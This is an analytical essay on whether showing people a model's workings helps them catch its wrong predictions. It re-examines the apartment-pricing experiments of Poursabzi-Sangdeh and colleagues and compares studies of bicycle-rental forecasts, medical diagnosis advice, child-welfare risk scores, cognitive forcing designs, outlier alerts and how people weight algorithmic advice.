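Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the clear model's disadvantage disappeared when people saw the message. Their evidence is that the gap was significant without the message but not with it. But this can happen even when the two gaps are almost equal. For example, if the standard error is $30,000, a gap of $60,000 is significant at the 5% level and a gap of $55,000 is not.

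The proper test asks whether the gap changed, which statisticians call an interaction. The paper's appendix includes interaction tests for the first three experiments but not for the fourth, and none of the three hypotheses that the researchers registered for Experiment 4 was about the interaction. Their public data and code would let anyone run the test. A rough version is possible from the published numbers, using

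change in gap = gap without message − gap with message

standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two gaps. Dividing a gap by its test statistic gives its standard error, which comes to between $30,000 and $31,000 for three of the four gaps. The fourth gap is too close to zero for this method, so the calculation assumes that its standard error is about the same.

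| Apartment | Change in gap | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft | $110,000 | $43,000 | 2.6 |
| 350 sq ft | $60,000 | $44,000 | 1.4 |

The evidence that the message narrowed the gap is fairly good for apartment 12 (p is about 0.01), but the change for the smaller apartment could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17). The 95% confidence interval for the smaller apartment's remaining gap runs from about $10,000 in favour of the clear model to $110,000 against it, so the message may not have narrowed that gap at all.

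The gap shrank by about $85,000 on average across the two apartments. The same people priced both, so their answers are probably correlated and the second apartment adds less information than a separate experiment would. Even if the correlation were perfect, the change would be about two standard errors. The message probably reduced the clear model's disadvantage, but the evidence that it eliminated that disadvantage is good for only one apartment.

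### Noticing the oddity or following an instruction

A narrower gap would still not prove that overload caused the original gap, because the message both drew attention to the unusual combination and told people to take it into account. Some may have lowered their price because they noticed that three bathrooms made no sense in such a small apartment, and others because they took the red warning as a sign that the researchers expected them to.

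If enough people followed the instruction, the groups would end up with similar prices, whatever had caused the earlier difference. Prices would also become similar if people with the clear model had noticed the bathrooms all along but thought the formula accounted for them properly, until the warning made them doubt it.

A better control would put a similar message on some ordinary apartments. If people cut those prices by as much, they would probably be obeying the message. Another group could see a message that stated the unusual fact without telling them to use it. Experiment 4 had neither control.

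The message also left people's estimates well above a sensible price. Knowing that an apartment is unusual isn't enough to work out how much to take off. The lowest group average for the 350-square-foot apartment was $840,000, nearly twice the formula's price for the same space with one bathroom.

### The display with the most detail

CLEAR-8 did better than CLEAR-2 on apartment 12, with an average estimate that was lower by $100,000 in Experiment 1 and $10,000 in Experiment 2. If the amount of detail caused people to miss odd facts, CLEAR-8 should have done worst.

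Those two groups differ in more than the number of coefficients. For instance, CLEAR-8 participants could see that their model used the number of bedrooms. Comparing each group with its black-box counterpart helps allow for this, because people with the eight-feature black box also gave lower estimates than people with the two-feature one. Judging by the average estimates, revealing eight coefficients did no more harm than revealing two, since estimates rose by almost the same amount for both models. The effect of visibility on deviation did not differ significantly between the models in Experiment 1 (p = 0.07) or Experiment 2 (p = 0.13).

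In Experiment 4, the clear display added only two coefficients and an adjustment, yet the disadvantage was as large as before. Overload might still be the cause if a few coefficients are enough to distract people and more of them add little, but "overload" would then be a strange name for it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find support for overload in the CLEAR-8 group's results on the ten ordinary apartments. After seeing the results, they compared this group with the other three model groups together. CLEAR-8 participants were worst at predicting the model, and they also did worse on two other measures:

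| Measure, ordinary apartments | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger deviation from the model | t(994) = 2.37, p = 0.018 | t(594) = 2.49, p = 0.012 |
| Larger prediction error | t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007 | t(594) = 4.78, p < 0.001 |

The pattern appeared in both experiments, so it is less likely to be a chance result of searching the data. The researchers note that the differences in prediction error are small in practical terms.

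The pattern is weak evidence for the overload explanation, though. Overload is meant to explain why people stayed too close to the model on apartment 12, but on ordinary apartments the CLEAR-8 group strayed further from it. A confusing screen could conceivably cause both by making people less accurate in general, but then almost any poor result would count as support for overload.

The results on ordinary apartments also have simpler explanations. Predicting the eight-feature model's output requires a lot of arithmetic, and the confusing deduction for each room may have led people to question the model. Neither explanation implies that people overlooked an odd fact about an apartment.

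### Other reasons to accept the inflated price

A visible formula might persuade people to accept a wrong prediction. Someone who sees that the model adds $350,000 for each of the three bathrooms has a reason to accept its prediction of $1.5 million, and may stop looking for a problem.

Clear models might persuade people only when a price looks wrong at first sight, since people don't need persuading to accept an ordinary price. If clear models were persuasive in general, people should have followed them more closely on ordinary apartments too, but in Experiment 1 they followed them slightly less closely. The narrower explanation fits Experiments 1 and 2, as well as Experiment 4, where the message gave people reason to doubt that the formula suited the apartment.

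The result of Experiment 3 is harder to explain by persuasion. Participants saw the same formula for apartment 12 before they gave their final price, but the clear display made no detectable difference. Perhaps people are harder to persuade once they have given their own price.

People may also have learned how much the formula adds for a bathroom, as the pilot for Experiment 3 suggested, and come to believe that amount was right. They could then notice all three bathrooms and still find the inflated price reasonable. This would explain why the effect appeared in Experiments 1 and 2, where people practised with the formula before they reached the odd apartments, but not in Experiment 3, where they made their first estimates before seeing any coefficients.

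If persuasion or learning is the explanation, people read the number of bathrooms. If overload is the explanation, many missed it or did not take it in. In Experiments 1 and 2, anyone in CLEAR-2 who worked out the prediction for apartment 12 had to multiply the bathroom coefficient by three. They can't have overlooked the number, although they may have used it without asking whether it was plausible. Many participants probably didn't do the full calculation, so overload could still apply to them.

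The remaining explanation is that people with a black box wrongly assumed the model would account for the odd combination, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer from the low guesses. When the model then predicted $1.5 million, the large gap between their guess and the prediction might have made people look again.

But low guesses don't prove that people had noticed anything odd. The practice set for Experiment 1 included a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, for which the model showed $800,000. A participant who remembered that price and overlooked the extra bathrooms would also have guessed too low for apartment 12. On its own, assuming that the model has already allowed for the three bathrooms should also make people correct it less, because it gives them a good reason to accept the price. People who can see the formula know that the model hasn't made that allowance.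 The assumption helps to explain the results only if the low guess acts as an anchor or the surprise prompts a second look. In Experiment 4, the gap appeared without a stated guess, so neither effect could have depended on one there.

### The lack of attention measures

These explanations all concern what people noticed or thought, but the experiments mainly recorded prices. In their abstract, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write only that the harm was "seemingly due to information overload".

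A simple check would be to ask participants, just after they priced apartment 12, how many bathrooms it had. If the coefficients distracted people, fewer of those with the clear model should know the answer than of those with the black box. If people instead found the formula persuasive, or learned from it what a bathroom was worth, those with the clear model should know the answer at least as often. Eye tracking could show whether people read the number, but not whether they found it odd.

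An experiment could further separate the explanations by showing one group the real coefficients and another group the same amount of irrelevant numerical detail in the same places. If the problem is distraction, the irrelevant numbers should do as much harm as the coefficients. But people couldn't use them to justify a price of $1.5 million or learn from them that a bathroom is worth $350,000.

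## Whether the finding holds for other models, tasks and users

The apartment experiments used linear models, one pricing task and online workers with no particular knowledge of property. As of late 2026, no other team seems to have published a direct replication. Several studies are similar in some respects, but their results vary widely. In one, people did better than a faulty transparent model. In another, about two-thirds of the data scientists thought a model was ready for use despite faults planted in its data.

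### What a like-for-like test needs

An experiment on whether visible workings help people catch errors has to meet three conditions:

- Everyone gets the same predictions for the same cases.
- The researchers choose at random who sees the model's workings and who sees only its predictions. If people chose for themselves, the effect of the display would be mixed up with the habits of those who wanted to see it.
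- Some predictions are badly wrong, and the researchers analyse those separately. Suppose a display makes people's estimates $2,000 more accurate on each of 19 ordinary cases and $30,000 less accurate on one odd case. It makes them more accurate on average but worse at catching the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues met all three conditions with apartment 12. Bohlen and colleagues also randomly showed or hid a single model's curves, but they compared errors averaged over all of a person's predictions, good and bad.

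Studies in the wider field are hard to compare. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers with tasks as different as predicting re-arrest, counting jellybeans in a picture and recommending medicine to aliens. The papers also differ in the kind of help people get and in what counts as success, so two results that seem to conflict may come from studies of different questions.

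### Learning where a clear model fails

People can do well against a transparent model if they have had a chance to learn its faults. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people with at least a year of work experience to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a GAM. The researchers deliberately fitted the GAM to too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as more rentals at high wind speeds.

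Participants learned at the start that the model was imperfect and that inaccurate predictions had caused trouble for the rental service. They then practised on 16 cases and received feedback on their own accuracy and the model's. The model did well on eight of these cases and badly on the other eight, which the researchers had picked from the ranges where its curves were most distorted. In the test, participants saw a similar set of new cases without feedback and could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy.

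In the test, participants were off by 99 bicycles on average and the model by 121 (t(41) = −6.96, p < 0.001). Participants also answered multiple-choice questions about where the model went badly wrong, each listing six ranges of feature values. They picked the right range 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

The second result is modest. If people either knew an answer or guessed, a score of 33% would mean that they knew only about 20% of the answers. People can also beat a model without knowing where it fails, by averaging its predictions with their own. If their estimates are about as accurate as the model's and the two sets of errors are unrelated, averaging cuts the typical error by about 29%. The participants' error was 18% lower than the model's. Nobody made predictions without the model, so the accuracy of people's own estimates is unknown.

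The study also can't show whether the curves helped, because no group used a black-box model. Everyone saw the model's predictions and curves, and the groups differed only in whether they also had a chatbot that answered questions about the model or a written set of questions and answers. They did about equally well, with average errors of 101 and 98 bicycles. The practice cases may have taught people all they needed to know, and Kruschel and colleagues plan to test this in a larger study with a black-box group.

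Models also make mistakes on cases unlike those in their data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) examined such cases using linear models for three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The researchers fitted the models for these two tasks only to defendants aged about 25 or over, then tested them on younger defendants too. In the third task, people identified a person's profession from a short biography, and the unfamiliar cases were biographies shorter than any in the model's data.

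The table shows how often people and models were right when working alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Re-arrest | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had 1,296 online participants in six groups, and everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group saw the model's predictions with a simple display that used colours to show whether each fact pushed the prediction up or down. Another group saw the same kind of predictions with a fuller display that showed the coefficients and let people change the facts to see how the prediction changed.

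The fuller display did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any task, and in the pretrial task, the group that used it throughout agreed with them most often. So showing people more of a linear model again did not help them catch its errors. This only partly supports the apartment result, because the colours had already revealed something about the model. No group saw predictions without any explanation, so the study does not show whether the colours themselves helped or harmed.

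Liu and colleagues also found that people in the pretrial task agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. They suggest that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the same drop appeared in the group that never saw the model or its predictions, where "agreement" means only that a person happened to give the same answer as the model. The drop may therefore have occurred because people's own opinions about young defendants differed from the model's predictions, without anyone noticing an error.

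Most of these errors probably couldn't be detected from the facts on the screen, even by someone who understood the coefficients perfectly. The researchers balanced the outcomes so that a coin toss would be right half the time, and the models were right only 55% or 56% of the time on young defendants.

In a small pilot, 15 people thought aloud while using the model, and they tended to reject predictions whose explanations clashed with their intuitions. One person asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would obey the rules. The odd deduction for each extra room in the CLEAR-8 display may have had the same effect. A coefficient that looks wrong gives people a reason to doubt every prediction that depends on it, including accurate ones.

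### What expertise adds

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who might be expected to read a visible model better than online workers do. The researchers watched 11 of them examine a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find, mostly by tampering with the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at that age.

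Six participants had a GAM with its curves, and the other five had SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a black-box model's prediction. The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Only four participants caught the problem with age.

One participant with the GAM noticed the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This is only one remark, but it bears on the explanations for the apartment result. Someone suffering from information overload would have overlooked the odd value, whereas this participant saw it and seems to have taken the display as a reason to believe it.

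The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled displays in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of its readiness for use were not detectably lower. Overall, only 18% of participants rated the model's readiness as low, and 14% were neutral. People with more experience read the displays more accurately and gave lower ratings, which suggests that expertise helps, though more experienced people may also differ in other ways.

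Everyone in both parts of the study had a display, so Kaur and colleagues can't show that displays made people trust the model more. Their participants also judged a whole model and its data, rather than deciding whether to accept one prediction. The case for clear models is strongest for this kind of work, but most of the planted faults were still missed by most of the data scientists who were looking at the model directly.

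Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of models, because it gives people another way to judge the case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would have to leave home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

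A glitch then fed the tool wrong inputs, often a zero where a family's records held another value, so some displayed scores differed from those the model should have given. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

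In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression to examine the same episode and again found that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones. Workers showed a slight tendency to follow the tool too readily when they needed a supervisor's approval to turn a case down.

These workers handled wrong scores better than the apartment participants handled wrong prices, but they may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They heard the calls, could open the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who ignored the score would still tend to investigate the families with the most worrying records, whose correct scores would have been high. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues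 (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones, so a wrong score in the middle range would do little damage.

The hotline study is limited as a test of transparency because it had no random assignment and its tool displayed a score without showing how it was calculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the glitch, or might have led workers to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

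One good argument for transparent models is that they could help people notice wrong inputs. If the display had listed no earlier reports for a family with many on file, a worker who knew the file could have seen the mistake at once. The apartment experiments contained no mistyped or missing inputs, so they provide no evidence about whether people catch such errors.

### Why a stated reason is not a visible model

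*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. The researchers gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, 3,855 decisions in total. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, received AI advice, and could then revise their answer. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and was right about 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive the advice with or without a written clinical reason, and measured accuracy as the percentage a student gave to the correct diagnosis.

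According to the abstract and introduction, the reasons raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The results section gives different figures, with gains of 6.0 or 6.3 points and losses of 4.4 or 4.9. The researchers also report an overall gain of 3.2 points. The figures in the abstract would produce a smaller one:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points

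The 6.0 and 4.4 in the results section do produce 3.2, so the figures in the abstract are probably mistaken or out of date. The direction is the same throughout, but the loss of 4.4 points is less certain than the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 8.6.

A display can therefore make people more accurate overall while making them worse at resisting errors. If the gain and loss per case stay the same, reasons help on average whenever

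share of advice that is right > loss / (gain + loss)

This threshold is 42% using the 6.0 and 4.4 from the results section, and 52% using the figures in the abstract. Most systems worth using are right more often than that. But the average is not very reassuring when one missed error does far more harm than one extra correct answer does good.

The harm was greatest among students who had the right diagnosis before they received wrong advice. On average, they gave that diagnosis 79.9% before the advice, then 35.7% if the advice came without a reason and 21.3% if it came with one. So the advice itself caused most of the drop, and the reason added to it.

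Greater knowledge did not protect students from this effect. When the AI was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy by 10 points among the quarter of students with the most accurate first answers, and by 2.6 points among the least accurate quarter. However, the better students' accuracy could fall further, because without reasons they gave the correct diagnosis 25.5% of the time after wrong advice, compared with 9.2% for the weakest students.

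These results resemble the apartment results, but a written reason differs from a visible model in several ways. For example, it covers only one recommendation. In the researchers' example, the AI recommends a diagnosis because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white-cell count, among other signs. A student can't work out from this what the AI would have recommended if the white-cell count had been normal. By contrast, anyone with the apartment formula can take away two bathrooms and see that the price falls by $700,000.

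The reason an AI gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. A language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. A linear model's coefficients don't have this problem because the model uses them to calculate its prediction.

Finally, a written reason is an argument for one side. It cites the symptoms that fit the recommended diagnosis and can omit those that don't. The apartment display listed every term, including those that lowered the price. The students who received reasons therefore got extra medical argument as well as an apparent look inside the system. The experiment is good evidence that a fluent argument makes wrong advice more persuasive, but not that a column of coefficients does.

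In the third apartment experiment, visible coefficients did no detectable harm after people had made their own estimates. The medical experiment weakens the hope that answering first protects people. The medical students also answered before they saw any advice, and the reasons still led many of them to abandon a correct answer. One difference is that the students saw the advice for each case soon after giving their own answer, while the apartment participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model.

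### Feedback, warnings and the kind of error

The bicycle participants had several advantages over the apartment participants. Perhaps the most important was that they saw the model fail on half of the practice cases, in the same ranges where it would fail in the test. The apartment participants also learned the true answers during practice, but those answers gave no hint that the model overvalued extra bathrooms.

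Frequent failures also make people more suspicious in general. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) describe this effect with a simple model of a judge who learns when an algorithm has been wrong. In words, it is

chance of following the next recommendation = usual chance − a penalty that grows with the share of past errors

The formula is an assumption about behaviour that the researchers explore mathematically and in simulations. If it is roughly right, people will look more vigilant in an experiment with many errors than they would be in ordinary use. Participants in the bicycle experiment saw bad predictions half the time, whereas someone whose model fails once in 50 cases would have much less reason to look for faults. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that the even split may have affected how much people relied on the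 model, and they plan to use a more realistic error rate.

The bicycle participants also knew from the beginning that the model was flawed. Such a general warning could change the effect of seeing the model, since people who expect faults may search the curves for them, while those who expect good advice may find the curves reassuring. Researchers would have to vary the warning and the model's visibility separately to test this. The fourth apartment experiment did so, but its message was about particular apartments, so people also learned where to look for faults.

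The kind of error probably matters too. Some of the bicycle model's faults were in the effect of a single feature. A curve that predicts more rentals in high winds looks wrong to anyone who has cycled in wind, and a person who notices this once can watch for the same error in every windy hour. The apartment formula has no such obvious flaw. A price of $350,000 for a Manhattan bathroom may seem reasonable, and the prediction for apartment 12 looks absurd only when a reader considers the number of bathrooms together with the single bedroom and small floor area.

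Clear models may therefore help people notice a fault in one feature's effect but do little to help them notice bad combinations of features. This would explain why the bicycle and apartment results differ, but no study has tested both kinds of fault with and without a visible model. The census study is a reason to doubt this explanation, because the jump at age 38 was a fault in one feature and most of the data scientists still missed it. They had no practice cases to show them where the model failed.

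### Repeated exposure

People who use a model at work see it far more often than participants in a single session do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of help from algorithms. Only 51 of them dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience. The researchers divide the overall effect of such help into two parts:

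overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference help makes to people getting it for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference between these first-time users and people who have had help all along. It can go in either direction, because experience may make people complacent, tired of the advice or better at judging when to follow it.

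The effect of visible coefficients can be divided in the same way. In the first apartment experiment, participants saw apartment 12 after 21 others, and by then visible coefficients raised the average estimate for the two-feature model by $120,000. All of that increase could have been immediate, or, for example, $40,000 might have been immediate and the other $80,000 might have built up as people got used to the coefficients.

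Researchers could hide the coefficients from one group until apartment 12 to separate the display's immediate effect from the effect of getting used to it. A large immediate effect would suggest that the display distracts or persuades people as soon as they see it, while a large habituation effect would fit the idea that people gradually learn to value every bathroom at $350,000.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have lost an algorithm's help with people who never had it. This matters for the hotline workers, who could judge a case without a score because they had done so before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would handle wrong scores as well. Those workers would have the same records to check but perhaps much less practice reading them.

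## Displays that help people notice a wrong prediction

Designers can test better displays without knowing why visible coefficients did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest alerting people when a case may be an outlier, asking for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the model's internals until they ask for them. Other researchers have tried listing the facts a model uses, or proposed replacing its prediction with a few facts chosen for the case.

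### Outlier alerts

The red message in Experiment 4 lowered people's estimates for the odd apartments, but the researchers had picked those apartments by hand. In ordinary use, a second model would have to pick them. It would learn which combinations of features are common in past data and flag new cases that don't fit.

The simplest version just counts. Suppose an agency has records of 1,000 sales (the numbers are invented):

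| | 1 bathroom | 2 bathrooms | 3 bathrooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom | 380 | 19 | 1 | 400 |
| 2 bedrooms | 150 | 190 | 10 | 350 |
| 3 bedrooms | 25 | 140 | 85 | 250 |
| Total | 555 | 349 | 96 | 1,000 |

One-bedroom apartments make up 40% of the sales and three-bathroom apartments almost 10%, so checking each feature separately would reveal nothing odd about apartment 12. If the two features were unrelated, about 38 apartments would have one bedroom and three bathrooms, but only one does. An alert for combinations with fewer than five past sales would therefore flag apartment 12.

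Counting stops working with more features, because almost every apartment is unique once floor area and maintenance fee are included. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for features that tend to rise together. For two features,

squared distance = (x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are the numbers of standard deviations by which each feature differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation between the features. Suppose ρ is 0.7 for bedrooms and bathrooms. An apartment that is one standard deviation above average in bedrooms and two above in bathrooms scores 4.3. One that is one *below* average in bedrooms and two above in bathrooms scores 15.3. If the features followed bell curves, about one apartment in nine would score at least 4.3, but only about one in 2,000 would reach 15.3.

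Either method needs a threshold, and one that flags more apartments brings false alarms. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms, a combination with 19 past sales in the table. To catch it, the agency would have to flag every apartment whose combination had fewer than 20 past sales, which means 30 apartments in every 1,000 instead of one. The model would price some of those correctly even though they are unusual.

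Suppose the model errs badly on 40% of the flagged apartments and 5% of the others. The alert then catches 12 bad errors, raises 18 false alarms and misses about 49 bad errors among the 970 apartments it doesn't flag. It misses about four-fifths of the bad errors, even though they are eight times as common among flagged apartments as among the others. The missed errors would include errors like the one on apartment 3, which no alert based on the listed features can catch. People might also take the absence of an alert as a sign that they can trust the price.

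Experiment 4 tested a perfect alert, because the message appeared only on the two apartments that the model badly overpriced. People who had seen more false alarms than useful alerts would probably give the message less attention.

A general warning doesn't require a second model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and reports that warnings reduced the bias they picked up from it. But a general warning doesn't identify which cases to doubt, so it may also make people more suspicious of good advice.

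### Estimating first

Someone who has to price apartment 12 without help must look at its features and may notice the bathrooms. Showing the model's coefficients did no detectable harm in Experiment 3, but all participants estimated the price before seeing the model's prediction, so there was no comparison group that skipped this step.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran a more direct test in which people saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with an explanation of how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

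Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was unsure. Three "cognitive forcing" designs made it harder to accept advice quickly. People had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another condition had no AI. Each participant tried two randomly chosen designs, and the analysis covers 199 people.

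| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient more than tripled with designs that forced them to think, and the share who copied the AI's wrong choice fell from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did much better than either group, so these designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

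The forcing designs did not improve accuracy over all meals. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of them, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when correct advice was shown immediately, and about 67% with a forcing design. People given a forcing design seem to have resisted both good and bad advice a little more.

The experiment doesn't show whether estimating first is better than the other two designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but only about 44 people tried each one, too few to reliably detect any but a large difference. If a 30-second delay works as well as estimating first, the benefit may come mainly from having more time to look at the case.

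People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A designer who chooses the display users say they prefer could therefore choose the one that leads them to miss more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best replacements from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Only the first gain was significant, but the two gains differ by no more than about one and a half standard errors, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

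Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Answering first also failed to protect many of the medical students from wrong advice.

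The record may be mixed partly because checking takes effort. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Making a first estimate gets a person to look at the case, but it doesn't make the advice easier to check. Multiplying out the apartment formula only confirms that the model applied its own rule. A more useful display might show the apartment's three bathrooms next to the usual number for apartments of that size.

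### Hiding the workings until someone asks

The button in the meal experiment hid the whole suggestion. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose a milder design that keeps the predicted price on the screen and hides only the coefficients until the user clicks. The meal experiment did not test this design.

In Experiment 4, visible coefficients without the message raised the average estimate for apartment 12 by $110,000. If one person in five opened the coefficients and reacted in the same way, the average would rise by only about $22,000. This suggests that hiding the coefficients would remove most of their harm, but people would be no better at catching the error than the black-box group.

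The result could be better if the people who click are those who already suspect a problem. Someone who found three bathrooms strange could open the formula, see that they account for $1,050,000, and use this to decide how much to subtract from the prediction. Someone who had missed the bathrooms would have no reason to click, so the button would help people correct a wrong prediction but not notice one.

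People may like having a button that shows the formula. Liu and colleagues found that people thought a model's help was more useful when the display let them explore the model, though their performance improved little. The stronger argument for the button is that it lets auditors and engineers see the formula without showing it to everyone.

### Listing the facts that the model uses

Asking for a first estimate has a side effect. It leaves people with two numbers, their own and the model's, and the obvious thing to do with two numbers is to settle somewhere between them. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that this is a mistake when a person has facts that the algorithm lacks. They call the habit naive advice weighting:

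final estimate = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w stays the same from case to case, whether or not the person has any useful extra information. The better method is to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only for the missing facts:

final estimate = algorithm's prediction + effect of the facts it does not use

In an invented example, a garden shop manager tends to underestimate ordinary demand. An algorithm forecasts sales from past sales and the season. The manager also knows that a school is about to buy 40 flowerpots.

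| | Flowerpots | Watering cans |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own estimate | 120 | 80 |
| Effect of facts the algorithm does not use | +40 | 0 |
| Actual demand | 140 | 100 |
| Averaging with w = 0.5 | 110 | 90 |
| Adjusting for the missing facts | 140 | 100 |

Averaging keeps the manager's estimate too close to the algorithm's for flowerpots and moves it away needlessly for watering cans. No other weight fixes both errors, because the algorithm's prediction should get a weight of 1 for watering cans, and even a weight of 0 only gets the manager to 120 for flowerpots.

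In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The second experiment tested feature transparency, the researchers' term for telling people which features the algorithm uses. This cut prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. In the garden shop example, the manager can't tell whether to add the school's order without knowing if the prediction already includes it. If the algorithm had already counted the order, its prediction would be 140, and a manager who added another 40 would end up at 180.

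In a third experiment, the researchers tried to steer people away from averaging altogether, so that they would depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information. This cut prediction error by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of how much the extra steering adds.

A list of the model's features shows people which facts they still need to allow for, while coefficients show how much weight the model has already given each of the other facts. Everyone in the apartment experiments had the list, and the harm came from adding the coefficients, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

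They also concern different errors. A list of features helps when the model lacks a fact, as in the broken-leg problem. The eight-feature model had all the facts it needed about apartment 12 but combined them badly. Someone who had learned to adjust only for missing facts would see bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area on the list and accept the $1.5 million price. Steering people away from averaging could therefore make this kind of error harder to correct.

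Experts also have trouble combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, though more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they knew themselves. Two readings of the same scan share much of their evidence, so treating them as independent counts that evidence twice.

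Telling people what a model lacks does not always help. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 people to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, without naming the town. Participants practised on 12 houses with feedback and then priced 12 more without it. They could see some features that the model did not use. The researchers varied whether people learned about this gap during practice and whether they were also reminded, at each house, which features the model lacked.

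The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but not more accurate. Among people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, learning about the gap during practice made predictions worse, and the reminders reduced this harm. One possible reason is that a person can know that the model ignores a feature without knowing how much to adjust the prediction for it. The garden manager knew that the school wanted exactly 40 pots, whereas few people could put a price on the feature that the housing model ignored. Holstein and colleagues measured accuracy over all the houses, so their results don't show whether the reminders helped with the model's worst errors.

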